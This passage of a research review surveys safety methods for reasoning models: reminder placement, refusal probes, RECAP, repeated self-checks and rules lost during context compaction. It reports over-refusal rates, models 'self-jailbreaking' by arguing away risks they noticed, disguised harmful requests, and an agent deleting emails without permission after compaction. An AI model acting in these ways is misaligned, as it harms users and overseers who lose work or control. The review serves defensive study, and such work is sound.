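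The developers also measured how often six models refused 500 ordinary harmless requests. The refusal rate rose in four models and fell in two, and ended between 7.0 and 13.8 per cent. That is high for requests that mostly don't sound dangerous, and the rate could be much higher on a test such as XSTest.

PreSafe makes the safety decision before the trace begins, so a request that it refuses gets no reasoning at all. This works well when the harm is obvious. But if the model misclassifies the question about cleaning products as a request to make poison gas, it refuses without any reasoning that could show that the user wants a safety warning. The experiments don't include a version trained to make the same decision after some reasoning, so they can't show that deciding before the trace is better than deciding during it.

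### The effect on mathematics

Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at other tasks, and developers usually check for this by testing the model on maths. The table shows the percentage accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 before and after each method.

| Method and model | Tested by | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePath, Llama-8B | Jeung and colleagues | 90.4 → 84.0 | 53.3 → 50.0 |
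| SafePath, Llama-8B | Yang and colleagues | 75.2 → 72.8 | 40.0 → 23.3 |
| SafePath, Qwen-7B | Jeung and colleagues | 94.8 → 94.4 | 46.7 → 46.7 |
| SafePath, Qwen-7B | Yang and colleagues | 78.4 → 77.4 | 46.7 → 40.0 |
| SafePath, Qwen-7B | PreSafe's developers | 89.8 → 90.4 | 50.0 → 48.8 |
| SafeToken, Llama-8B | Yang and colleagues | 75.2 → 75.2 | 40.0 → 26.7 |
| SafeToken, Qwen-7B | Yang and colleagues | 78.4 → 82.0 | 46.7 → 53.3 |
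| PreSafe, Qwen-7B | PreSafe's developers | 89.8 → 90.7 | 50.0 → 46.0 |

The starting scores differ so much between teams that only the changes within a row are useful to compare. The clearest loss is SafePath's drop from 90.4 to 84.0 per cent on MATH-500, which is 32 problems out of 500. The drop from 40.0 to 23.3 per cent on AIME is larger but covers only five problems, so it could be chance. None of the methods clearly lowered the Qwen-7B model's maths scores.

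With SafeThink, R1-Onevision's accuracy on a set of maths problems with images fell only from 65.2 to 65.0 per cent. When Ghosal and colleagues raised the safety threshold from 0 to 0.3, so that SafeThink intervened more often, accuracy fell to 61.4 per cent. The higher threshold reduced harmful compliance only slightly more than the original one did.

Good maths scores are weak evidence that a model still answers harmless requests, because maths problems rarely sound dangerous. In tests by Yang and colleagues, SafePath lowered the Qwen-7B model's score on MATH-500 by one percentage point but raised its over-refusal rate on XSTest from 13.2 to 54.8 per cent.

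## Moving the safety thought to the middle or the end

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports an experiment that moved a safety sentence, unchanged, from the start of the trace to a later point. Thinking Intervention means inserting a sentence into a model's trace as if the model had written it. SafePath, SafeToken, SafeThink and PreSafe all act at or near the start of the trace, and none of the experiments on them tested such a move.

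### The same sentence in three places

The researchers put the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" at the beginning, middle or end of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They tested the model on XSTest's 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and counted only full refusals of harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones as correct.

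The model refused fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, when the safety sentence came later in the trace. In one condition, the prompt also included an instruction to be responsible. There, the model refused about 70 per cent of the harmful requests and answered about 96 per cent of the harmless ones when the sentence came at the start, compared with about 50 and 98 per cent when it came later. With the early sentence, the model therefore refused about 40 more harmful requests and about five more harmless ones. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, moving the sentence to the middle or end lowered refusals by 10 to 20 percentage points.

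The later sentence still seems to have increased refusals. Adding the sentence at the start raised refusals on XSTest by about 30 points over the prompt alone, which implies a rate of about 40 per cent without it. On these rounded figures, the later sentence had roughly a third of the effect of the early one.

The researchers suggest that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has gone on. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that a safety sentence at the end has only the answer left to influence. To test this, an experimenter could insert the sentence at different points and make the model write the same amount of reasoning after it each time. If the late sentence then worked as well as the early one, it had been weak only because too little reasoning followed it. If it stayed weak, the earlier reasoning had probably made the model harder to redirect.

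The wording also suits the start of a trace better. The sentence describes the assistant's character and doesn't call for any check of the request, so at the end it gives the model no reason to review its plan. The team tried a longer version, which ended "So I need to verify the dangerousness of the user's request." This raised refusals of harmful requests on XSTest by about 10 points and cut full answers to harmless ones by more than 10. They tested it only at the start, but an instruction to check might work better later, when the model has some reasoning to review.

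### Does a reminder in the trace get more attention?

To explain why Thinking Intervention works, the researchers looked at attention in a 14-billion-parameter model as it answered a request about how people made an incendiary weapon. The model complied when the prompt ended with "You are a safe assistant" but refused when its reasoning trace began with "I am a safe assistant". Later reasoning tokens attended much more to the sentence when it was in the trace.

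The comparison uses one request and measures attention only in the model's final layer. The refusal followed a trace of three sentences, one of which was the reminder, while the compliant trace ran to many paragraphs. Because a fixed total of attention is divided among the tokens, the reminder would have had a larger share in the short trace even if the model treated every token alike. The extra attention could therefore be a result of the refusal as much as its cause. The comparison also doesn't test late placement, because both sentences came before the model had written any reasoning of its own.

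### The refusal cliff

A late reminder of harm could help a model that has lost track of it during its reasoning. But Yin and colleagues found that in several models with poor safety records, their probe's estimate of refusal dropped only in the last few tokens, a pattern they call the refusal cliff.

The probe computes:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations at a token, w and b are learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The estimate is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. After training on 256 examples, the probe correctly classified more than 95 per cent of held-out examples.

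The estimate drops sharply at the fixed text that marks the end of the trace. Because this text is always the same, the activations there can differ between traces only through what attention brings in from earlier tokens. The drop doesn't occur after harmless requests, but this is only weak evidence that it is specific to harmful ones, because the estimate for harmless requests is already low and has little room to fall. The comparison with safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking is more informative, because their estimates barely dropped at this text and sometimes rose.

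Yin and colleagues traced the drop to particular attention heads by passing each head's output through the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed the estimate down. The researchers disabled these heads to bring harmful compliance below 10 per cent. So the outcome can still change at the very end of a trace, at least when someone alters the model's internal calculation. The results for this intervention cover only harmful requests, and disabling the heads may also have made the model refuse harmless ones.

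The team also used the cliff to choose training data. They subtracted each trace's final estimate from its earlier plateau, and trained models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, harmful compliance on one test fell from 32 to 5 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent after training on the full set. That is a large reduction for so little data, but the published comparison has no group of 700 examples picked at random, so the reduction may not be due to selecting examples by the cliff.

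### Why the three curves have different shapes

Differences in what each team measured explain most of the apparent conflict between the refusal cliff and two other findings. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal collapses at the first token of the trace, while Ri and colleagues found a U-shaped curve.

| Finding | What the curve measures | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse at the first token | The strength of a refusal signal taken from a related chat model | Drops as the trace begins |
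| U-shaped curve | How far apart traces that end in refusal are from traces that end in compliance | High, low, high |
| Refusal cliff | A probe's estimate that the model will refuse | Rises, levels off, drops at the end |

The U-shaped curve shows a difference between two groups of traces, while the other two show a level, which can fall even as the difference grows. Suppose a model complies in four out of five traces, and the probe's estimate is 0.8 in all of them at the halfway point. By the end, the estimate is still 0.8 in the traces that lead to refusal but has dropped to 0.1 in the rest. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.24, which looks like a cliff. But the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 0.7, which would appear as the rise at the right-hand end of the U.

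Something similar can happen at the start. If the signal falls from 10 to 4 before a refusal and from 8 to 2 before compliance, it is much weaker in both cases, but the gap between them is still 2. A probe could therefore still predict the outcome from the first token.

(These numbers are invented, and the models differ too. Phi-4-Reasoning has a U-shaped curve but little or no cliff, so in that model the groups must move apart at the end in some other way, perhaps because the signal rises before refusals.)

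Yang's and Yin's results for the same two distilled models are still in tension. Yang's signal is low from the first token onwards, while Yin's stays high until the last few tokens. The most likely explanation is that the two signals track different things. Yang's depends on how a chat model opens its answer, so it probably reflects an upcoming refusal, while Yin's probe may be detecting harm. A model could recognise harm throughout its trace without ever being close to refusing. Applying all three measures to the same traces would test this.

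The curves don't show when the decision happens; finding that out requires resampling. When the first sentence or two settles the outcome, as Yamaguchi and colleagues often found in the distilled Llama model, the cliff probably marks where an earlier decision shows up in the answer, not a last-minute reversal.

### Noticing harm and arguing it away

Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps, judging by the text of the traces. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, used one language model to judge whether a trace showed awareness of risk and another to judge whether the answer was harmful. The traces showed awareness of the risk for 94.2 per cent of harmful requests, yet 52.3 per cent of the answers were harmful. So in at least 46.5 per cent of cases, a model recognised the risk and still gave a harmful answer.

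The researchers call this self-jailbreak, because the model talks itself out of its own safety judgment. They sorted what went wrong in traces from five models, using about 2,000 requests:

- Warning (46 to 53 per cent, depending on the model): the model decides that it can give the harmful content if it adds a warning.
- Benign reframing (36 to 48 per cent): it notices the risk, then settles on an innocent reading of what the user wants.
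- Failure to identify harm (1 to 9 per cent): it never recognises the problem.
- Logical fallacy (0.5 to 2.4 per cent): it notices the risk but falls for a contradiction built into the request.

Raising the question of harm again would have added little in most of these traces, because they already contained the question and a bad answer to it. Some of Asch's listeners similarly explained away "evasive" at the end of a favourable list, although in these traces the concern came first and the reasoning that dismissed it came later. This pattern would also explain why models in Yin's experiments refused more often when the researchers cut their reasoning short.

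Benign reframing isn't always a mistake, though. A model that sees "poisonous gas" in the question about cleaning products and concludes that the user wants to stay safe has reframed the request correctly. Training a model never to reinterpret a worrying request would probably produce more over-refusal. Reframing is right when the innocent reading fits the request, and a count of reframings in harmful cases can't show how well a model distinguishes requests that fit from those that don't.

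### When the trace and the answer differ

An unsafe trace can also lead to a safe answer. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored the traces and answers of 15 models separately, using about 41,000 requests per model. Two AI judges rated each text from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on 20 principles, such as preventing physical harm and complying with the law. A rating of 4 or more on any principle counted as unsafe.

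The researchers call an unsafe trace with a safe answer a leak, and a safe trace with an unsafe answer an escape. In one leak, a model worked through practical details of a poisoning before it refused to help. A late safety thought can still make the answer safe, but it can't remove the harmful text already in the trace, which matters if anyone can read it. Escapes make traces a less reliable way to predict what a model will do.

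Traces scored worse than answers on average in all 15 models, but the gaps were small. The largest, in Gemini-Pro-3.1, averaged 0.0278 points per principle, or about half a point per request when summed over all 20 principles. Some of the gap may not reflect a safety problem, because a trace that names a danger in order to decide against it gives a judge more to object to than a one-line refusal does.

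### Training models to recover

Leaks show that models sometimes recover from a bad line of reasoning, and training can make this much more common. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first measured how much a flawed start reduces safety in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They took the first 200 words of reasoning traces from the least safe of five distilled models and had the other four continue from them. The four models' average share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 58 to 37 per cent. When the openings came from the safest model instead, the average for the remaining four rose from 44 to 64 per cent.

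A separately trained model, Qwen3-4B, held up better. It usually recovered even from the worst openings, which reduced its share of safe responses from 95 to 77 per cent. Even openings from the safest distilled model reduced that share to 84 per cent, because that model was less safe than Qwen3-4B.

The researchers' training method, RECAP, turns flawed openings into practice:

1. They take a set of harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and maths problems.
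2. For about half of the harmful and harmless requests, they supply the first 500 words or so of a trace that heads the wrong way. Harmful requests get an opening that plans to help, and harmless ones get an opening that plans to refuse.
3. The model writes the rest of the trace and the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards good final answers and adjusts the model only on the words it wrote itself.

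To earn the reward, the model has to abandon the plan it was given. The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, and the last shows the score for helpful responses on XSTest's harmless requests.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | After a harmful opening | Disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests |
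|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama-8B, ordinary training | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama-8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |
| Qwen-14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 96.0 |
| Qwen-14B, ordinary training | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 96.8 |
| Qwen-14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 96.8 |

RECAP did much better than SafePath or SafeToken because it steeply reduced harmful compliance without increasing over-refusal. The improvement also carried over to disguised requests with no supplied opening. RECAP inserts no safety thought when the model is in use, so the model makes any correction itself.

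When Peng and colleagues supplied safe openings for the model's responses to harmful requests during training, the model ended up less safe than with no supplied openings. It could earn the reward by continuing from a safe opening, so it never learned to correct a bad one. Supplying flawed openings for every harmful request also worked less well than supplying them for some, apparently because the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.

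In a harder test, the researchers replaced the whole trace with a harmful one and made the model answer without any further reasoning. The RECAP-trained Llama model still gave a safe answer 98 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent after ordinary training. A model can therefore reject harmful reasoning as late as the answer itself. But it may simply have learned to judge the request and ignore a trace that conflicts with its judgment, which would make it safer without making it better at reasoning about safety.

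Mao and colleagues tested a late correction more directly. Their training framework, Chain-of-Guardrail, has two versions. Safety Backtrack keeps the model's original trace and adds a self-check at the end, and Safety Recomposition rewrites the faulty analysis and plan. Both versions train the model on the corrected traces and the safe answers that follow from them. The table gives harmful compliance in per cent, on SORRY-Bench and then on a set of disguised requests.

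| Model | Original | Self-check at the end | Rewritten analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.5 / 38.8 | 17.1 / 8.0 | 13.4 / 9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.5 / 34.0 | 11.8 / 6.4 | 12.5 / 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.6 / 35.2 | 14.6 / 8.8 | 7.1 / 3.2 |

The self-check at the end did nearly as well as the rewritten analysis in the smallest model and clearly worse in the largest, but it removed most of the harmful compliance in all three models. This is the best evidence here that a safety thought at the end can work. The self-check differs from the late sentence in Thinking Intervention in three ways: the model wrote it, it was about the particular request, and training taught the model to act on it. Any of these could explain its larger effect.

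The main results don't include a test of over-refusal, which is a serious gap. All 15,000 training requests were harmful, so the model could have done well by learning to end every check with a refusal. RECAP's training set included harmless requests with overcautious openings, so its model had to learn to correct itself toward answering as well as toward refusing.

### A fresh review of the finished draft

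A safety thought at the end of a trace and a separate review of the draft both come late, but they are very different. The late thought comes after everything the model has already written, including any argument that a warning is enough or that the user means well. A separate review can start from only the request and the draft:

late thought: P(refuse | request, trace, safety thought)

fresh review: P(reject | request, draft, review instructions)

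The review isn't biased by the direction the trace has already taken. The reviewer can also judge what the answer contains, while a safety thought at the start relies on a guess about it. A disguised request may look innocent until the harmful details appear in the draft, and the cleaning question may look alarming until the draft turns out to be a list of warnings. A reviewer that also reads the trace gets more context but may be persuaded by the same bad arguments.

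A separate pass might help. Models rarely change their answer to a maths problem when they reflect within the same reasoning trace, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro raised accuracy by running a model again with an instruction to reconsider. These results may not carry over to safety, though, and a model that reviews its own draft may miss the same disguised requests twice.

Thinking Intervention reports the closest safety experiment, in which a second model rewrote the first model's trace to remove anything harmful. This usually did no better than a one-sentence reminder at the start. On XSTest, the reminder led to more refusals of harmful requests and more answers to harmless ones than the rewriting did in three of the four prompting conditions. On SORRY-Bench, the reminder did better in all four, by less than 3 points.

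But this was a poor test of reviewing. The second model had only 7 billion parameters, while the first had 32 billion. Its instructions were to prevent harmful output and didn't mention harmless requests. Its prompt included the trace but not the user's request, so it often had to judge the reasoning without knowing exactly what the user had asked. It also edited the trace before the first model answered, so it never saw a finished draft.

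The actions a reviewer can take matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 5 of 100 harmless ones. A reviewer reads only the answers that help, and blocks 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Harmful compliance falls from 20 to 4, but over-refusal rises from 5 to almost 10. Even a perfectly accurate reviewer could not bring over-refusal below 5, because it cannot reverse the model's refusals.

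If the reviewer also reads refusals, and sends back 60 per cent of the mistaken ones and 2 per cent of the correct ones for the model to answer, over-refusal drops to just under 7 and harmful compliance rises slightly, to between 5 and 6. A review that can only block answers reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal, so it needs the power to overturn refusals before it can correct both kinds of mistake.

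## Raising safety repeatedly

A model can also check for harm several times in one response. Repeated checks could catch harm that first appears partway through. But each check takes extra time and is another chance to refuse a harmless request.

Developers have tried checking safety at fixed intervals, checking when a signal appears in the model's calculations, and training the model to decide when to check.

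### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose one check catches half of all harmful traces. If four such checks were independent, about 6 per cent (0.5⁴) of harmful traces would get past all of them. False alarms also accumulate. If one check wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless traces, 20 independent checks would flag about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰) at least once. If a single flag is enough for a refusal, the model could refuse a third of harmless requests even though each check looks very accurate.

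Checks by one model on one trace are not independent, however. They all rely on the same knowledge, so a disguised request that gets past the first check will probably get past the fourth. Each check also draws on all the text that was available to the earlier ones, so an early argument that the user means well can affect every check.

Suppose half of the harmful traces are easy to recognise, and each check catches 90 per cent of them. The other half are well disguised, and each check catches 10 per cent of them. One check still catches half of all harmful traces, but four checks now miss (0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴)/2, or 33 per cent, instead of 6 per cent.

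Dependence between checks also limits false alarms. Suppose they come only from 4 per cent of harmless traces, each of which sets off a check half the time. One check flags 2 per cent of harmless traces, as before, but 20 checks can't flag more than 4 per cent. Repetition may therefore help less than the simple calculation suggests, but also cause fewer false alarms.

### Checking every 32 tokens

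Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, tested a method called Progressive Self-Reflection on chat models, which answer without a reasoning trace. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 tokens of its answer.
2. The software has the same model complete a sentence about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, and compares the probabilities of the two words.
3. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the software removes the sentence and the model continues.
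4. If "harmful" is more likely, the software goes back to the last point that passed a check. The model then tries again or gives a safe fallback response.

The software removes the sentence each time, so the check never becomes part of the prefix. Unlike a safety reminder, it can steer what the model writes next only by rejecting text.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful compliance, in per cent, by number of checks. One test began the harmful response for the model, and the other disguised the request with a word game. The "if independent" columns show what the rate would be if every further check stopped the same share of harmful responses as the first.

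| Checks | Response already started | If independent | Word game | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 0.03 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 | below 0.01 | 60.3 | 64.7 |
| Until the answer ends | 5.9 | – | 46.2 | – |

When the response had already been started, the first check stopped 86 per cent of the harmful responses, while the second stopped only about a tenth of those that remained. The model presumably failed to identify most of these as harmful at the first check, and asking again rarely changed that.

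The word games gave a very different result. The first check stopped only 4 per cent of harmful responses, but later checks kept helping, slightly more than they would have if the checks had been independent. The harm probably became clearer as the answer went on, so each check had new evidence to use. This did not happen in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eight checks reduced harmful compliance on the word games only from 95.8 to 91.6 per cent.

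Extra checks also slow the model down on ordinary tasks, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks each request needs, with more going to suspicious requests. With a fixed limit of one check, Llama took 4,822 seconds to summarise a set of harmless conversations, and its harmful compliance on a separate test was 10 per cent. When the network set the number of checks, the time fell to about 4,000 seconds and harmful compliance fell to 8 per cent.

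Phan and colleagues later compared intervals from 1 to 256 tokens and found that 16 balanced safety and speed better than their original 32. They suggest that long intervals can skip over important parts of an answer.

The method hardly changed Llama's accuracy on maths and general knowledge. But the main results don't show how often the repeated checks made the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous (over-refusal).

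### Waiting for low entropy

SafeRemind adds a reminder to the reasoning trace when the model seems to have become certain of what to write. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, measure this certainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over every possible next token, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and an 80/20 split gives 0.50.

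SafeRemind's software calculates the entropy of the next token at the end of each paragraph in the trace. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the limit on reminders has not been reached, the software inserts a fixed text that begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" The text lists kinds of harm and warns that adding a disclaimer may not be enough. The default limit is one, so SafeRemind normally chooses when to insert a single reminder and doesn't repeat it.

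The case for this timing comes from 87 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Another model sorted their paragraphs into four kinds: self-questioning about whether the request was safe, refusing or redirecting, planning harm, and neutral. Self-questioning made up 15 per cent of paragraphs in traces that led to safe answers and 4 per cent in the rest. Entropy averaged 1.296 just before self-questioning and 1.473 before other paragraphs (p = 0.032). Kim and colleagues conclude that models question themselves after committing to a line of reasoning, and that a reminder then can reopen the decision.

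This is a lot to conclude from a small difference in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, while commitment concerns the final decision. A model can give "Wait" a high probability as its next word when it could still either refuse or comply. It can also split the probability between "First" and "Next" in a plan that it is certain to finish. SafeRemind's threshold of 0.5 is also far below the average entropy before self-questioning, so the method doesn't closely imitate the moments when the model questions itself.

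Kim and colleagues also compared their timing of the reminder with fixed positions. The table gives results, in per cent, for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Position of the reminder | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0 | 4.4 | 88.4 |
| In the prompt | 86.0 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| Always in the trace | 100.0 | 31.6 | 79.6 |
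| In the answer | 99.0 | 23.6 | 74.4 |
| In the trace at low entropy, at most once | 90.0 | 19.2 | 86.2 |
| In the trace at low entropy, up to four times | 97.0 | 24.4 | – |

Waiting for low entropy before inserting a reminder preserved maths accuracy best and caused the fewest refusals of harmless requests, but it also prevented less harm than a fixed reminder in the trace or answer. All of this could be because some traces never reach the threshold and so get no reminder. A fair test of the timing would insert the same number of reminders at random paragraph breaks, but the comparison doesn't include this condition.

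Raising the limit from one reminder to four produced 7 more safe responses per 100 harmful requests, but the model also refused about 13 more of the 250 harmless ones. A single reminder in the answer did slightly better than a limit of four on both counts, although it lowered maths accuracy. All the refusal figures may be too high, because the researchers counted any response containing a word such as "illegal" or "unethical" as a refusal.

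The reminder's wording mattered too. When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, only 68 per cent of its responses to harmful requests were safe, compared with 90 per cent with a fixed reminder. The model's reminders were often vague, apparently because the harmful request influenced them. Macar and colleagues had more success with a model's own sentences, but they chose those sentences for their meaning, whereas SafeRemind's experiment used whatever the model wrote.

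### Training the model to check each step

Reasoning-to-Defend trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, collected reasoning traces from a larger model, had a separate safety model label the steps, and trained smaller models to write both. An extra part of the loss rewards the correct label over its opposite:

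loss = −log [P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(opposite))]

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the opposite label 0.3, the loss is −log(2/3), or about 0.41. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is 1.10. The labels stay in the trace, so an "unsafe" label becomes part of the prefix and can steer the next step towards refusal.

The table shows the percentage of harmful compliance, averaged over three kinds of disguised request. In one condition, the researchers only added a prompt asking for safety-aware reasoning. In another, they trained the model but ended its reasoning early, which left responses of about 30 words.

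| Model | Original | Prompt only | Trained | Trained, reasoning ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 47.7 | 43.7 | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 51.3 | 21.0 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 50.3 | 37.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 |

The trained models kept about nine tenths of the improvement when they did almost no reasoning and so had little chance to check themselves. The training must therefore have worked mainly by changing how the models judged a request, and much less through the repeated checks.

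The labels still seem to be useful during training. When Zhu and colleagues removed them from the training data, QwQ-32B's harmful compliance on one kind of disguised request rose from 2 to 28 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, removing them made almost no difference on two of the three kinds of disguised request. Learning to label steps may teach some models to recognise harm better, even if they later recognise it without going through the steps.

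The training did not seem to increase over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless requests, the share that Qwen2.5-14B answered in full rose by 4.8 percentage points. The training data included ordinary requests with helpful answers, so a model could not do well by labelling everything unsafe.

SafePath's opening sentence, "Let's think about safety first", can also recur later in a response, although its developers trained the model only to open with it. Jeung and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model used the sentence an average of 0.22 times in response to a maths problem, 1.71 times for a plainly harmful request, and more than 8 times for a harmful request that another model had repeatedly rewritten to get past the safeguards.

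Jeung and colleagues interpret this as the model responding more strongly to greater danger. But a sentence can also recur because it has already appeared, as Ding and colleagues found with "wait". It would take resampling to find out whether the eighth repetition changed anything, because counting repetitions doesn't show their effect.

### When asking again does little

Telling a model to keep checking itself often has little effect. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests hidden in a letter puzzle. Only 10 per cent of its responses were safe, and a prompt telling it to criticise its own answer as it wrote raised this to 15 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same prompt reduced safe responses to another kind of disguised request from 53 to 44 per cent.

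Training the model to stop and reflect partway through an answer raised the figure on the letter puzzles to 92 per cent. Ma and colleagues cut harmful answers at random points and had GPT-5 write a reflection that recognised the harm and changed direction. They trained the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward safe answers, with a bonus if the model had reflected first and a penalty of the same size if it reflected but still gave a harmful answer.

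The bonus for reflection improved safety only up to a point. Without it, 84 per cent of responses to the puzzles were safe, compared with 92 per cent when the bonus was 0.3. Raising it to 0.8 did not improve safety on the puzzles further, and it cut accuracy on a general language test from 68 to 60 per cent. The second and final stage of training made reflection shorter. Responses to plainly harmful requests averaged 392 tokens after the first stage and 303 after the second, close to the original model's 296.

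Progressive Self-Reflection needs no training and worked well on some of its tests. It makes the model choose between "harmless" and "harmful", and the software acts on that choice. A prompt for self-criticism instead relies on the model to identify the problem, state it and change its response.

Even a model that reliably acts on its checks can only fix the problems they detect. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on shopping tasks with many requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 50.8 per cent of the tasks correctly without repairs, 55.8 per cent when it looked for its own mistakes and repaired them, and 98.3 per cent when the benchmark's own checker identified the requirements it had failed to meet. The model could fix almost everything once it knew what was wrong, so the gap between the last two results shows how much a model can miss when it reviews its own work. However,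 these tasks aren't about safety, and real users rarely have a perfect checker.

Later rounds of review may also find less. Wang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents*, had models review their own programs for security flaws with the help of earlier repairs. They estimate that the first round captured about 90 per cent of the important repair patterns, while later rounds mostly improved style. Reviewing could also break working code. Among programs written by Qwen3-coder-plus, the share with no detected security flaw rose from 83.7 to 94.9 per cent, but the share that worked correctly fell from 86.7 to 80.1 per cent.

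### Instructions that fade in conversation

In a long conversation, a rule the user stated once may be thousands of tokens back by the time it matters. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models' accuracy in following users' constraints fell by up to 12 per cent over 50 turns in several kinds of conversation. Models did worse when users added constraints one after another than when they gave them all at once. Accuracy jumped when a user replaced the old constraints with new ones, which suggests that a recently stated rule is easier to follow.

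The decline can be much faster in a small model. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 88.7 per cent of the constraints in force at the first turn but only 65.3 per cent at the eighth. Having the model restate the rules before every answer made every measure worse. Its list matched the actual rules only 0.3 per cent of the time, because the model left some out and invented others, and repeating the list reinforced the wrong rules. A larger model would probably write a better list, but software that keeps the original wording avoids the problem.

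An instruction's effect can fade even when it is constantly reinforced. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's activations at every token to make it follow an instruction. Its score still fell to 0.75 over ten turns, but training on long conversations kept it between 1.33 and 1.49. A related method, which had the same training on long conversations but gave the instruction in words only at the first turn, had fallen to 0.12 by the tenth. The two methods differ in more than how often they apply the instruction, but the size of the gap suggests that renewing an instruction helps.

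### Rules lost from summaries

Agents, which are models that take actions with software tools, can work for hours and fill the available context. Their software then usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model can no longer attend to it even weakly, as it might to a distant rule still in the context.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message telling it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 per cent). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where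 the summary kept the instruction (8 per cent).

Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The reminder only partly undid the effect of the summary. In one published example, the summary had described the task as deleting unwanted emails, so the model read the restated rule alongside a misleading account of what the user wanted.

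Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern in seven models from different developers. In one scenario, a company rule forbids emails to outsiders, and a user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After compaction, the average violation rate was 30 per cent, with individual models ranging from 0 to 59 per cent. Across a wider set of summaries, agents broke 38 per cent of the rules that the summaries left out and none of those they kept.

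A further test separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of context length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given the full text of about 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. These contexts were short by current standards, so the test doesn't show whether a rule's influence fades over much longer ones.

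Company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, need repeating much more than general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company-specific rules but by only 6 points for the general norms. A model can check for harm without being told to, because its training covers many kinds of harm, but it can't infer that a particular company requires approval for any purchase above $100.

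Repeated compaction loses more rules, but the losses slow after the first summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gave agents three rules and reports that about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If every summary dropped a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten. The rules that survive the first summary seem to be easier to keep, just as harmful responses that pass a first check tend to be harder to catch.

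### When to renew a rule

The most reliable remedy so far is to keep the rules out of the summary and add them back unchanged. Chen put the original rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and the violation rate returned to 0 per cent in all seven models. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the user's rules before compaction, which preserved more than 90 per cent of them, while ordinary summaries kept 17 per cent on average.

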